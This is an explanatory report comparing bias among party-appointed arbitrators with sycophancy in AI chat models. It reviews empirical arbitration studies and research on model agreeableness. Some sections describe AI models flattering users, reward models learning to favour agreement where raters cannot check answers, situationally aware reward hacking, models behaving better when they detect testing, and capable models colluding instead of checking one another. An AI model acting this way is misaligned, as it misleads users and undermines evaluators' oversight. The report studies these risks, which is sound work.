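In a five-week project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) found that 52 per cent of the retold stories had lost important details. Excluding those stories lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. The forum's readers also mostly judge by Western norms. The forced choice prevented a model from replying that it would need to hear from the other person, which may be the best answer.

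In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), Klem and Peters repeated the test on newer models with 1,000 pairs. They tested each model through its consumer app and through the programming interface that developers and most researchers use. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 82.3 per cent of pairs through the programming interface but 43 per cent in the app. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 24 percentage points higher in the app. Companies add instructions and safety filters to their apps. Klem and Peters could not identify which feature mattered, but their results show that a model's score depends partly on the product around it.

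### Reasons to doubt the likeness

An arbitrator who pleases a client may personally receive the next fee, whereas the subscription for an AI model goes to the company that sells it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that developers tend to gain when agreeable models keep people using them, while users bear most of the risk. The company can act on its financial interest when it chooses training data or decides which version to release, so the pressure to please users remains even though the model itself is not paid.

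People also approve of correct answers. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that truthfulness is what people most often ask of AI. This doesn't show that users choose truthful models over flattering ones, but the need for approval clearly pushes models towards accuracy where people can check the answers, as when a programmer runs the code before rating it.

An invented example shows the limits of that protection. Raters compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one correct but unwelcome answer and one that wrongly agrees with the user. They choose the correct answer in the 70 pairs where they can check the facts, and the agreeable one in the 30 where they can't. Although the raters usually choose the correct answer, a reward model that can tell the two kinds of question apart will learn to score agreement higher on the 30 questions they couldn't check, and training will then make the assistant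 agreeable on those questions.

Developers have reputations to protect, much as arbitrators do. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) mention in *Social Sycophancy* that OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after public concern about its sycophancy. Yang and colleagues add that cases of serious harm, including a teenager's suicide, led to lawsuits against OpenAI. They also mention a backlash from users who had come to depend on GPT-4o, so a company's reputation can suffer from withdrawing an agreeable model as well as from releasing one. Like the arbitrator who leans slightly toward one side when setting damages, a model that is only a little too agreeable may never attract enough attention to harm its developer.

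Agreeableness may also come from sources other than approval, since much human writing is polite, and so are the example answers that developers use in supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues found that sycophancy in three families of small open models was mostly in place before preference training began. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that base models already defer to a claim in the question but mostly do not give way when someone objects to their answer. Even so, approval may have an influence before preference training, because other models, already trained on preferences, wrote many of the example answers.

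In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (2025), Batzner, Stocker and colleagues object to the word "sycophancy" because it presupposes a motive. A sycophant in the ordinary sense flatters people insincerely to gain something. They reviewed the usual ways of measuring sycophancy in models, such as describing the user's background, asking "Are you sure?" after an answer, planting misleading words in a question, and having another model grade the replies. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues recommend that researchers either measure this or use a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias".

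They are right that these tests cannot reveal a motive, although sycophancy as defined in this report does not require one. A user whose model confirms a false belief has a wrong answer whether or not the agreement feels like flattery. Perception matters much more to why training might favour such answers. Training on raters' judgments will reduce flattery if they recognise and dislike it, but increase it if they mistake it for good judgment. A test that records only the model's replies cannot distinguish these possibilities.

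### The two settings compared

The table compares a party-appointed arbitrator with an ordinary chat model.

| | Party-appointed arbitrator | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses** | One party, for one dispute | Raters and the company during development, then each user |
| **What the chooser can observe** | Conduct in the case, past results where known, and reputation among lawyers | The replies in front of them, but not those that other people receive |
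| **When the reward comes** | In a later case, if at all | During training, and in later versions if the company uses its users' reactions |
| **Who can object** | The opposing party, which also has its own appointee | Usually nobody |

Drift harms different parties in the two settings because different people do the choosing. An arbitrator who hopes for work from investors has a reason to favour investors over states. A chat model's training combines the preferences of many people who have little in common, though they may all like to hear that they are right, so its drift would be towards whoever is asking. A landlord and a tenant who consult the same model separately might each become more confident of winning, which would give neither an advantage but would make them less likely to settle.

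Users will find this hard to notice. A lawyer can ask colleagues how an arbitrator has ruled, but the tenant never sees what the model told the landlord. Cheng and colleagues observe that it is hard to judge from a single reply whether a model affirms people too readily. Researchers can check much more easily, because they can give a model the same dispute a thousand times, changing only which side is asking, with no memory carried over between trials. Nobody can do that with a working arbitrator's real cases, so Puig and Strezhnev had to use a survey with invented ones.

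The timing of the reward affects how long drift lasts. An arbitrator who hopes for another appointment loses that reason to please a client once he learns that it can never appoint him again. Training, by contrast, reinforces a model's answers immediately and repeatedly, and the effect stays in the model, so turning off the thumbs-up button would leave a finished model as agreeable as before.

The largest difference is probably that an AI model's user has no opponent in the conversation. In arbitration, either side can strike an arbitrator from a list, and even when one side appoints an arbitrator, the other can answer every argument and challenge an appointee who is not impartial. When a wife consults a model about her marriage, her husband has no say in which model she uses and cannot correct her account, and the model does not have to deal with him afterwards. Cheng and colleagues contrast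 the model with a friend, who may know both spouses and has to consider how one-sided advice will affect each of them.

A purely factual question has no absent opponent, because the user is the one who suffers from a wrong answer. A user who discovers the error can complain or switch to another model, which is a kind of veto that absent third parties lack. The argument that models face stronger pressure to seek approval is therefore most convincing when a user asks about someone else or about something that will never be checked.

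Another AI model might take the opponent's place. Cotra reports that optimists about AI safety hope to reward some models for finding faults in other models' work. Pessimists reply that very capable models with goals of their own might cooperate with one another instead. A simpler problem arises first with today's chat models, because a second model that has read only the wife's account can question her reasoning but lacks the husband's account.

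### Being shaped by approval and seeking it

A model may agree with users because training made agreement a habit, or because it represents that someone will judge its answer and selects the answer that person will like. Both would produce the same flattering review of a bad business plan. If told that an accountant was about to check the review, a model with a habit of agreeing might still flatter the user, whereas one that was selecting answers for approval would become more critical, because the accountant would approve of criticism.

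Among arbitrators, the affiliation effect is likewise closer to a habit, and the reappointment incentive is closer to a pursuit. The argument that models are under at least as much pressure as arbitrators requires only that models have the habit. Cotra's sycophants go beyond habit, since she describes them as models that "very literally and single-mindedly pursue human approval".

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how a habit of winning approval might turn into the pursuit of it. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend, for example by sounding right instead of being right. The paper hypothesises that models will come to do this while aware of their situation, including the fact that they are models in training. According to Cotra, optimists doubt that models will have long-term goals of this kind. They expect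 models to be more like tools, or to act largely from habit, and think her comparison with job applicants makes models seem too human.

The two-sided test cannot distinguish a habit of seeking approval from doing so knowingly, since either might lead a model to clear both mother and daughter. The difference matters most for later testing, because a habit should show up in a well-designed test, but a model that knowingly seeks approval has a reason to give good answers whenever it detects that it is being tested.

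### An AI model that drafts awards

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit organisation that administers disputes, released a tool it calls the AI Arbitrator for two-party construction cases without live witnesses. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described it as the first tool from a major arbitral institution to generate awards.

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both parties must agree to use the AI. If the respondent refuses, the AAA refunds the claimant's US$2,500 filing fee, and if the parties had already agreed to bring the case to the AAA, it goes through the ordinary procedure. If the respondent accepts, each side submits its arguments and evidence, and the AI summarises them for the parties to check. The AI then drafts an award with brief reasons.

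The AI also selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's national roster. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft and must sign the final award. If a party objects to the arbitrator on grounds such as bias, the AAA removes that arbitrator and the AI picks another. The parties never see the draft, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, so they cannot find out how much the human arbitrator changed.

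The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* records that the AAA built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. The AAA also has an internal committee to oversee it. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the developers used past AAA construction awards and then examples labelled by experts, so the system is not trained directly on the approval of the parties whose cases it handles. It could still inherit bias, because any drift in the old awards could pass into its drafts, and the developers may have started from a language model that had already gone through preference training.

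Under this arrangement, the AI receives arguments from two opposing sides, so unlike a chat model it has no single user to please. Either side can refuse the whole procedure. The human arbitrator also depends less on the parties, because neither of them appoints the arbitrator.

Some of the commercial pressure moves to the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which needs both sides to keep agreeing to the service. That gives it a reason to avoid favouring either one, much like an arbitrator on a strike list. But a builder with fifty disputes a year can learn how the AI Arbitrator tends to decide and refuse to use it if the results are unfavourable, while a homeowner with one dispute cannot. The human arbitrators may also benefit if the service grows. The AAA says in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* that it expects faster cases to create more work for them.

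The AAA also offers a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same technology to show a legal team, before it files, how a neutral arbitrator might see its case. Here only the team describes the dispute to the AI, and the team also judges whether the forecast was useful, as a user does with an ordinary chat model.

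## Do arbitrators shift toward the appointing party, or do parties pick those who already agree?

Because parties do not appoint at random, case records alone cannot show whether arbitrators shift toward their appointers or already agreed with them. Tracking one arbitrator across cases leaves the same ambiguity. Suppose an arbitrator reads treaties narrowly on whether a tribunal has jurisdiction, but generously on whether a state has expropriated an investment. States appoint him when jurisdiction is the main issue, and investors appoint him when expropriation is. He votes for his appointer every time, so he appears to follow whoever appoints him, although his views never change. To tell this apart from a real shift, a researcher would need to know as much about the case and the arbitrator as the lawyers who chose him.

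### A survey that assigned the appointments

Puig and Strezhnev avoided the selection problem by assigning hypothetical appointments at random. They asked arbitration professionals around the world to imagine being an arbitrator in a short invented case. Some read that a particular party had appointed them, while others read that the appointment was neutral or were not told who had made it. The participants then decided how the parties should share the costs of the arbitration, which arbitrators have a good deal of discretion over.

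Puig reported on the Wolters Kluwer blog that, among 266 participants, those who believed a party had appointed them were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other party pay. If 40 in 100 arbitrators would do so without knowing who appointed them, about 60 would do so for their appointer. Knowing who made the appointment therefore changes about one decision in five, provided that nobody reacts against the appointer.

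Selection cannot explain the difference, because random assignment gave each group a similar mix of opinions. Hope of reappointment cannot explain it either, because the appointing party was fictional. The remaining explanation is the affiliation effect. But the experiment does not show how participants came to favor the appointing party. They may have formed the habit over years of seeking real appointments and carried it into the survey.

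Rogers calls the experiment important and finds it notable that a bias appeared when so little was at stake, but she questions how well it applies to real cases. She quotes Susan Franck, a legal scholar who has also run experiments on arbitrators, on the difference between answering a survey for half an hour and living with a case for two or three years. It is unclear whether this difference would make bias weaker or stronger in real cases. Thousands of pages of evidence may leave an arbitrator less room to favour anyone, but a real appointer can also offer future work.

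The participants also decided alone, and Puig concedes that the experiment cannot show how individual biases affect a whole tribunal. Suppose, for illustration, that three members vote independently and each has an even chance of siding with the investor on costs. If the investor's appointee becomes 20 percentage points more likely to do so and the others don't change, the chance that a majority sides with the investor rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If the state's appointee also becomes 20 points less likely to do so, the chance returns to 50 per cent. Real members influence one another, so deliberation could make the effect smaller or larger.

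Rogers also objects that an experiment on one bias leaves out others that might offset it. In *The David Effect* (2017), for instance, Puig and Strezhnev argue that arbitrators favour underdogs. Arbitrators also want to stay on good terms with their colleagues and may fear that dissenting would harm them professionally. But these influences will not always offset affiliation. Sympathy for a poor state would restrain a rich investor's appointee, but it would push the state's own appointee further in its favour.

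Franck and her co-authors raised a more technical objection, which Rogers repeats. The experiment did not account for the fact that, in practice, investors who win usually recover their costs, while states that win usually do not. This custom might have made participants more generous to investors in general. But every group knew the same custom, so it could not by itself have produced a gap between groups that differed only in what they read about the appointment. It could have changed the size of the gap, since an arbitrator who thinks custom settles the matter has little discretion.

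Rogers also objects that research on bias tends to assume that each case has one correct outcome. This comparison does not need that assumption, because who appointed the arbitrator had no bearing on how costs should have been divided.

### Experts who thought one side had hired them

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review offenders' files. The experts believed that this was ordinary consulting work, so the study avoids the weakness of participants knowing that their case was invented. The researchers led some experts to think that the prosecution had hired them, and others that the defence had. According to Big Think, all the experts scored the same four files. They used two well-researched instruments for assessing how dangerous an offender is.

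Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap between the two groups' averages was 0.85 times the typical spread of scores within a group (d = 0.85). If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average expert on the prosecution side rated an offender as more dangerous than about 80 per cent of the defence experts did.

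The researchers assigned each expert to a side, so selection can't explain this result either. But the result could reflect affiliation, the hope of more work, or both, because the experts thought they had a real client who might hire them again if the report was useful. Puig and Strezhnev's participants had no such client, so the arbitration survey gives cleaner evidence of affiliation, though its setting was less realistic.

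An expert witness also works more closely with one party than an arbitrator does. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that being hired by one side can make an expert feel part of a team and give more weight to evidence that suits the client. An arbitrator hears both sides argue and should not discuss the merits privately with either, which ought to weaken both effects. The size of the difference among experts is therefore a poor guide to its size among arbitrators.

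The experts did not recognise the bias in themselves, even after Murrie and Boccaccini sent them their scores to compare with those of others, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. Randy Otto, a forensic psychologist at the University of South Florida, told the magazine that colleagues accept that the problem exists but sincerely believe it does not affect their own opinions. If arbitrators are similar, an appointee's honest statement that the appointment made no difference is weak evidence that it made none.

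Selection also operates among these experts, partly through their own choices about whom to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Neal measured their support for it on a scale from 1 to 9 and asked whose requests they would accept in capital cases. The defence, the prosecution and the court were all acceptable to 140 of them, while 42 would work for none of the three. Another 18 would refuse only the prosecution or would work for the defence alone, and nobody would work only for the prosecution. Average support for the death penalty was 2.04 among the 18, against 3.33 among those who would work for anyone.

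A defence lawyer in a capital case can hire a few opponents of the death penalty who refuse to work for the prosecution. Most of the experts would work for either side, which limits how much of the difference between the two sides' experts these refusals can explain. Neal points out that selection and affiliation can also reinforce each other, as when a lawyer hires an expert who already leans toward the lawyer's side and then persuades the expert of the lawyer's theory of the case. Likewise, an arbitrator who seems loyal to a party may have sympathised with it before the appointment and moved further toward it afterwards.

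### Whose appointees dissent

When an arbitrator dissents, outsiders can see how he or she voted. Van den Berg examined about 150 published awards and decisions in investment cases. In 34 of them a party-appointed arbitrator dissented, and every time the losing side had appointed the dissenter.

Part of this pattern may come from how van den Berg counted. Brower and Rosenberg quote him as including appointees of parties that had lost "in whole or in part". When an investor wins half of what it asked for, both sides have lost in part, so a dissent by either appointee would count. Even so, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Suppose that only 20 of the 34 cases had a clear loser, and that the two appointees were equally likely to dissent. The probability that all 20 dissents would come from the loser's appointee is about one in a million.

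Even if chance is ruled out, the score of 100 per cent could arise because parties select arbitrators who already share their outlook. Van den Berg doubts this, but he underestimates how strong selection could be. If a shared outlook alone led 95 of every 100 dissents to favour the appointer, all 34 would still do so about 17 per cent of the time. The score is evidence that appointees seldom dissent against the party that appointed them, but it doesn't show whether they moved toward that party once appointed or agreed with it already.

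Other counts are less uniform. Rogers reports that Puig found 54 separate opinions in investment cases. About 65 per cent favoured the appointing party, none went against it, and Puig could not tell whom the other 19 favoured. *Dissenting for career advancement* (Peinhardt and Miller, 2026) examines each arbitrator's first dissent in a larger set of cases. Of these dissents, 70 per cent of those by claimants' appointees favoured the claimant, and 76 per cent of those by states' appointees favoured the state. Peinhardt and Miller suggest that their figures may differ from van den Berg's because of the sample or the coding. They also write that almost all the dissents in their data favour the appointing party, which is hard to reconcile with these percentages.

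How separate opinions are coded matters because many barely disagree with the award. In *Wena v Egypt*, Egypt's appointee wrote two sentences saying he agreed with the whole award but was not persuaded that interest should compound quarterly. Van den Berg questions the need to say this separately. He thinks dissents are for matters of principle, and that an arbitrator who has failed to convince the others should go along with the majority. Rogers thinks such an opinion could reassure the losing party that its appointee was paying attention and still thought it had lost, which would make the award harder to attack. She faults both van den Berg and Puig for treating opinions that agree with the result as dissents.

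*Salini v Jordan* resembles the situation in Puig and Strezhnev's survey. The majority split the costs of the case equally, but Jordan's appointee wrote that the investors should bear two-thirds of the tribunal's costs for the main phase. Van den Berg considers this clearly a dissent, though one about "peanuts". If affiliation works as it did in the survey, its effect should appear most often in small, discretionary questions like this one. But Jordan's appointee may simply have had a better view of what was fair.

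### What unanimous awards can hide

Most tribunals produce no dissent. The share of unanimous decisions was 78 per cent in van den Berg's sample and 83 to 84 per cent in Puig's, as Rogers calculates, and 86 per cent in Peinhardt and Miller's. Rogers observes that if the worst suspicions about appointees were true, one might expect the losing party's appointee to dissent every time. She also thinks these rates of unanimity are high for a field with unsettled law, large sums at stake, strong political feelings and no duty to follow earlier awards.

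Van den Berg draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures, because separate opinions appeared in 22 per cent of the investment cases he studied but in only about 8 per cent of commercial arbitrations. Neither comparison is strong evidence. Commercial cases often depend on the terms of a contract, while investment tribunals interpret vague treaty standards on which lawyers sincerely disagree.

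In roughly four cases out of five, an appointee whose side lost recorded no disagreement, which counts against the idea that appointees act as a second set of advocates. But unanimous awards may hide bargaining. Rogers mentions the view that an appointee might accept that his side is liable in return for lower damages, interest or costs. An appointee who wanted to help a party that was certain to lose could do more for it this way than by dissenting. If such a bargain cut an award from $60 million to $50 million, the published decision would still be unanimous.

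Unanimity is therefore compatible with the survey result, because arbitrators can agree on who won in most cases and still lean toward their appointers on amounts and costs, where the law gives them the most freedom. Counting dissents cannot measure this lean because it misses any concessions an arbitrator won in private.

In Peinhardt and Miller's data, 61 per cent of dissents dealt with the merits of the claim, 31 per cent with jurisdiction and 24 per cent with damages, with some covering more than one. Claimants' appointees raised damages in 33 per cent of their dissents, and states' appointees in 19 per cent. Peinhardt and Miller infer that arbitrators need a plausible legal argument before they dissent, which limits how partisan they can be.

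### Does dissenting bring more work?

If parties reward loyalty, an arbitrator who dissents in favor of one side should receive more appointments from that side. Peinhardt and Miller tested this with 4,472 appointments held by 472 arbitrators in cases that ended by 2022. They recorded whether each person served in each case as an arbitrator appointed by the claimant, an arbitrator appointed by the state, president, a lawyer for either side, or an expert witness. They then estimated how the probability of serving in each role differed after a first dissent.

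| Role in a later case | Change after a first dissent, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Arbitrator appointed by a claimant | +11 |
| Arbitrator appointed by a state | +28 |
| President of the tribunal | −17 |
| Lawyer for a claimant | −10 |
| Lawyer for a state | −8 |
| Expert witness | −4 |

A first dissent in favour of a claimant was associated with a 19-point rise in the probability of serving as a claimant's arbitrator, and one in favour of a state with a 27-point rise in the probability of serving as a state's. Peinhardt and Miller interpret dissents as signals to future clients. In their account, an arbitrator who dissents advertises his sympathies but gains a reputation for being less collegial, and so serves as president less often.

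These figures, however, describe the mix of a person's later work, not the amount. The model estimates which role someone has in a case, given that they have one, so the six changes add up to zero. Suppose an arbitrator used to get ten jobs every five years: four appointments by parties, four as president and two as a lawyer. After a dissent, he still gets four appointments by parties but only one as president and one as a lawyer. Party appointments have risen from 40 to 67 per cent of his work, although their number hasn't changed.

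This may explain an apparent conflict with Strezhnev's 2015 paper, which linked dissent to fewer presidencies but not to later appointments by parties. If dissenters only lost presidencies, that paper would find this pattern, and party appointments would also make up a larger share of dissenters' appointments in Peinhardt and Miller's data. Both studies support the claim that dissent leads to fewer presidencies, but the claim that it leads to more work from parties is much less certain.

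Presidents rarely dissent; party-appointed arbitrators wrote 94 per cent of the separate opinions in Puig's count. An arbitrator whom parties appointed before a dissent is likely to get similar appointments afterwards, whatever the dissent said. Peinhardt and Miller adjust for gender, the wealth of the arbitrator's home country, government and academic experience, the rules of the case and the year, but not for the arbitrator's earlier roles, and they describe their results as correlations. They also note that some arbitrators' sympathies were probably well known before their first dissent, citing Brigitte Stern on the states' side and Charles Brower on the claimants'. Brower, who co-wrote the defence of party appointment, has ten dissents in the data, twice as many as anyone else, but leaving him out did not change the results.

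If parties choose arbitrators for their known sympathies, that could produce the whole pattern for claimants and states without any reward for dissenting. An arbitrator who reads treaties in investors' favour will sometimes dissent in their favour, and investors who know his views will keep appointing him. Even if parties did reward loyalty, the risk of losing other work might deter many arbitrators from dissenting. Only 83 of the 472 arbitrators had ever dissented, 68 of them just once, and Peinhardt and Miller point out that the legal work dissenters seem to lose may pay substantially more than arbitrating.

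### Do votes follow the hope of another case?

Even if parties reward loyalty, arbitrators may not respond to the reward. Rao (2019) looked for such a response in *Empirical Essays on the Institutional Design of Investor-State Dispute Settlement*, using votes and appointments from all publicly available ICSID arbitrations registered before 2016. Rao distinguished leanings that arbitrators held before their first appointment from two kinds of bias that appointments might cause. Arbitrators might vote to build a reputation that attracts future clients, or they might favour whoever had appointed them most often.

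Rao measured each arbitrator's reputation before a decision by comparing the share of their earlier votes that had gone to investors with the average for all arbitrators at the time. Rao then tested whether this reputation was related to the arbitrator's next vote. A similar test used the share of past appointments that had come from investors, states and other appointing bodies. Rao found no evidence of bias in either test. Over time, arbitrators' reputations moved toward the average and away from either side.

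In such tests, an ordinary record can look like deliberate balancing. If an arbitrator votes for investors in five of ten cases, and four of those votes come in the first five cases, only one can come in the last five, so the arbitrator seems to have changed course. To guard against such problems, Rao compared the real votes with placebo data, altered so that it could not contain such bias.

Rao's results are evidence against the idea that arbitrators gradually come to favour investors or states. They are weaker evidence on whether arbitrators favour the party that appointed them in the current case. An arbitrator who leans toward an investor this year and a state next year, because each appointed him, will end up with a balanced record. So Rao's findings and the affiliation effect in Puig and Strezhnev's survey can both be right. The tests also would not easily detect an arbitrator who favoured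 investors from his first case in the hope of a long career with them, since that would look like a sincere and settled opinion.

Another part of Rao's dissertation gives a reason to be cautious when a study finds no bias. Two earlier studies had found no evidence that investment tribunals disadvantage developing countries, and Rao found none when she re-analysed their data. In a larger set of about 300 awards, however, states belonging to the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, were about 18 percentage points less likely to lose than other states. The estimates from the smaller datasets were too imprecise to rule out a difference of that size.

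In *The Repeat Appointment Factor*, Kapeliuk (2010) examined ICSID awards on the merits from tribunals with at least one repeatedly appointed arbitrator, the group with the most to gain or lose from the market for appointments. Kapeliuk found no bias toward investors or states and no habit of splitting the difference, although individual arbitrators' records were not always balanced over time. Kapeliuk's explanation is that elite arbitrators protect a reputation for expertise and fairness, and so don't need to satisfy either party.

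The finding is stronger evidence against the claim that repeat arbitrators as a group favour investors than against the claim that appointees favour the party that appointed them. Awards may look balanced overall if the investor's appointee and the state's appointee lean equally far in opposite directions. Van Harten's research, which Rao summarises, also offers some contrary evidence, as frequently appointed arbitrators were more likely to interpret jurisdiction broadly, which helps investors and allows more cases to proceed. In later work, Kapeliuk compared experienced party appointees with newcomers and found no significant link between experience and either results or dissents. If arbitrators dissented mainly to advertise themselves, newcomers would probably dissent more, since fewer people know their views.

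Donaubauer, Neumayer and Nunnenkamp (2018), in *Winning or losing in investor-to-state dispute resolution*, found that arbitrators' past appointments predict results. They scored each arbitrator by subtracting appointments by states from appointments by investors, so an arbitrator with seven investor appointments and two state appointments scores five. The higher the tribunal president's score, the more likely the investor was to win. The same was true of the score of the state's appointee.

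Investors did better when the state's appointee had worked mostly for investors, even though an affiliation effect should pull that appointee toward the state. Something lasting about these arbitrators seems to matter more than who appointed them in the present case. They may have already favored investors, which led investors to choose them so often, or they may have come to favor investors while working for them. They might also hope for more work from investors. Selection is the simplest explanation, though a state with a weak case may also have had trouble finding a sympathetic arbitrator.

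Rao's null result can be consistent with this. Donaubauer and colleagues compare results across tribunals with different kinds of arbitrators, while Rao tests whether an arbitrator's votes shift as his reputation and appointments change. If arbitrators differ a good deal from one another but seldom change how they vote, Donaubauer and colleagues would find differences between tribunals even though Rao would find no shift. Parties would then have good reason to study a candidate's record before appointing him.

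### Judges with a date for renewal

Arbitrators never know when the next offer will come, so researchers cannot easily test whether their decisions change as it approaches. Researchers can test this with some elected judges, because their election dates are known in advance. In Pennsylvania, voters decide in a retention election every ten years whether to keep a trial judge. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, analysed sentences in 22,095 Pennsylvania criminal cases from the 1990s and found that judges became harsher as their next election approached.

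Huber and Gordon attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to this effect, an average of about 30 to 45 days per case. They argue that voters know little about judges' work but are more likely to hear about a sentence that was too light than one that was too heavy. Judges who want to stay in office can therefore protect themselves by sentencing severely.

This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of wanting another term. A judge's settled belief in long sentences is the same nine years before an election as nine weeks before it, so it cannot explain the change. The election date also doesn't depend on which crimes come before the court that year. And nobody appointed the judge for a particular case, so affiliation with an appointing party cannot explain the change either.

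The result shows that experienced judges, with a salary and a duty of impartiality, can still change their decisions when renewal is near. It does not transfer directly to arbitration, where lawyers and companies choose the arbitrators and can read an award closely, and where defendants' liberty is not at stake. Arbitrators have less job security than these judges, but pleasing one of their several audiences may offend another.

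Studies of other American judges, which Peinhardt and Miller review, suggest that how often judges dissent depends on whom they need to please. Elected state supreme court justices tended to suppress their dissents in death-penalty cases, where open disagreement could lose them votes. Federal appeals judges who hoped for promotion to the US Supreme Court dissented more often, to appeal to those who might appoint them. An arbitrator who hopes to preside has a reason to sign unanimous awards, while one who relies on party appointments may not, so researchers who average the two groups together could miss the incentive altogether.

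The table shows how far the main comparisons separate the possible causes.

| Research | Selection | Affiliation | Hope of another appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puig and Strezhnev, survey | Excluded | Measured | Excluded, except as a habit from real cases |
| Murrie and colleagues, forensic experts | Excluded | Measured together with the hope of work | Measured together with affiliation |
| Van den Berg, dissents | Possible cause | Possible cause | Possible cause |
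| Peinhardt and Miller, later careers | Possible cause of the pattern | Not tested | Tests for a reward, not for a response to it |
| Rao, votes over time | Treated as constant | Not tested for the current appointer | Tested; no evidence found |
| Donaubauer and colleagues, past appointments | Likely cause | Cannot explain the result for states' appointees | Possible cause |
| Huber and Gordon, elected judges | Excluded if judges' leanings are stable | Does not arise | Measured, with voters choosing |

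For arbitrators, the evidence that parties' choices matter is compatible with the evidence that knowing the appointer matters. Hiding who appointed an arbitrator from that arbitrator would address only the second effect. It is harder to establish from investment cases whether the hope of more work influences arbitrators' votes, because investors and states both keep returning and an arbitrator may want work from either. The incentive should be easier to detect where only one side will need an arbitrator again, as when a customer brings a claim against a brokerage firm.

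## What happens when only one side will need an arbitrator again

The defenders' argument that reputation keeps arbitrators fair holds only if both sides will need an arbitrator again and both know how each arbitrator has ruled. A customer with a claim against a brokerage firm usually won't need one again and doesn't know how the arbitrators have ruled in the past.

In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025) studied 4,699 claims that customers brought against American financial advisers between 1998 and 2019. In a 2018 version of the study, Egan and colleagues calculated that the average firm had appeared in 81 cases, while a customer typically has one. Neither side can choose a friendlier forum, because nearly all brokerage contracts require arbitration and FINRA runs all of it. FINRA draws its lists of arbitrators at random, so arbitrators' past rulings can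 affect their selection only through whom the parties strike and how they rank the rest.

### Measuring an arbitrator's leaning

Ideally, two arbitrators would decide the same case, and the one who awarded less would be the friendlier to industry. Egan and colleagues approximate this with a statistical model:

share of the claim awarded = case characteristics + place + year + arbitrator + unexplained remainder

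The case characteristics include the type of misconduct alleged, the financial product, the size of the claim and the adviser's disciplinary record. The arbitrator term measures the arbitrator's leaning. On average, customers received 53 per cent of what they asked for. If an arbitrator awards 39 per cent in cases where colleagues in the same place and year would award 53, that arbitrator leans 14 percentage points towards industry. This is also the typical distance (one standard deviation) between an arbitrator and the average, and it is worth $33,600 on the median claim of $240,000.

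Some arbitrators seem to lean one way only by luck. For example, one who happens to hear three weak claims will look harsh. The 14-point figure already allows for this, but another of the study's figures needs more caution. Case characteristics, place and year explain 19 per cent of the variation in awards, and adding the arbitrator's identity raises this to 55 per cent. But when Egan and colleagues shuffled the arbitrators randomly among the cases, the model still explained 37 per cent, because a model with thousands of arbitrators and only a few cases for each will fit the data partly by chance. So about half of the increase seems to be real.

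Some of these leanings probably have little to do with wanting more work. *Attorneys as Arbitrators* (Choi, Fisch and Pritchard, 2009) examined 6,724 awards involving 422 randomly selected securities arbitrators. Those who had donated to Democratic candidates awarded more, which seems to reflect a settled outlook. Arbitrators who had represented brokerage firms as lawyers in other cases awarded less, mainly when they chaired the panel, but those who had represented investors did not award more. The brokerage lawyers may have sympathised with the industry or wanted to keep it as a client.

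### Who survives the strikes

If firms and customers knew the arbitrators equally well, leaning towards industry would not help an arbitrator avoid being struck from the list. Egan and colleagues had the full list of candidates, as well as the names of those who served, for 536 cases. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50 per cent more likely to be chosen than those who gave above-average awards.

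That estimate comes from arbitrators with at least five awards who had also chaired a panel. The relationship was less than half as strong among all the arbitrators on the lists, and stronger among those with at least seven awards. We would expect this pattern if leaning matters but is hard to measure from a handful of awards. The direction of the relationship is more certain than the 50 per cent figure.

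Parties might also keep choosing certain arbitrators for cases that deserve low awards, which would make fair arbitrators look harsh. To test this, the researchers used the distance between an arbitrator's home and the hearing, which affects who serves but should not affect what the customer deserves. Taking distance into account barely changed the estimates of arbitrators' leanings.

Customers could in principle research arbitrators as the firms do, because FINRA tells both sides which cases each candidate has heard and publishes the awards. Some brokerage firms reportedly keep private rankings of arbitrators, but few customers would build one for a single dispute. About 94 per cent of customers had a lawyer, but their arbitrators were no more generous than those of customers who represented themselves. About a fifth used lawyers from a bar association that specialises in investors' claims,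 and these customers ended up with arbitrators whose awards were about 8 percentage points higher.

The evidence that a firm's own experience helps is weaker. Once the researchers allowed for differences between cases, firms with many past cases did not get noticeably friendlier arbitrators than firms with few. The advantage may depend more on having someone on the firm's side who keeps records than on how often the firm has arbitrated.

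In 2007 a new rule limited each side to striking four names out of ten, where previously it could strike as many as it liked. If firms gain from striking generous arbitrators, the limit should have helped those arbitrators. In a 2021 revision of the study, Egan and colleagues estimated that being one standard deviation more generous lowered an arbitrator's chance of serving in a given year by 1.24 percentage points before the change and 0.64 points after it. This fits their explanation, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance.

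### Competition among arbitrators

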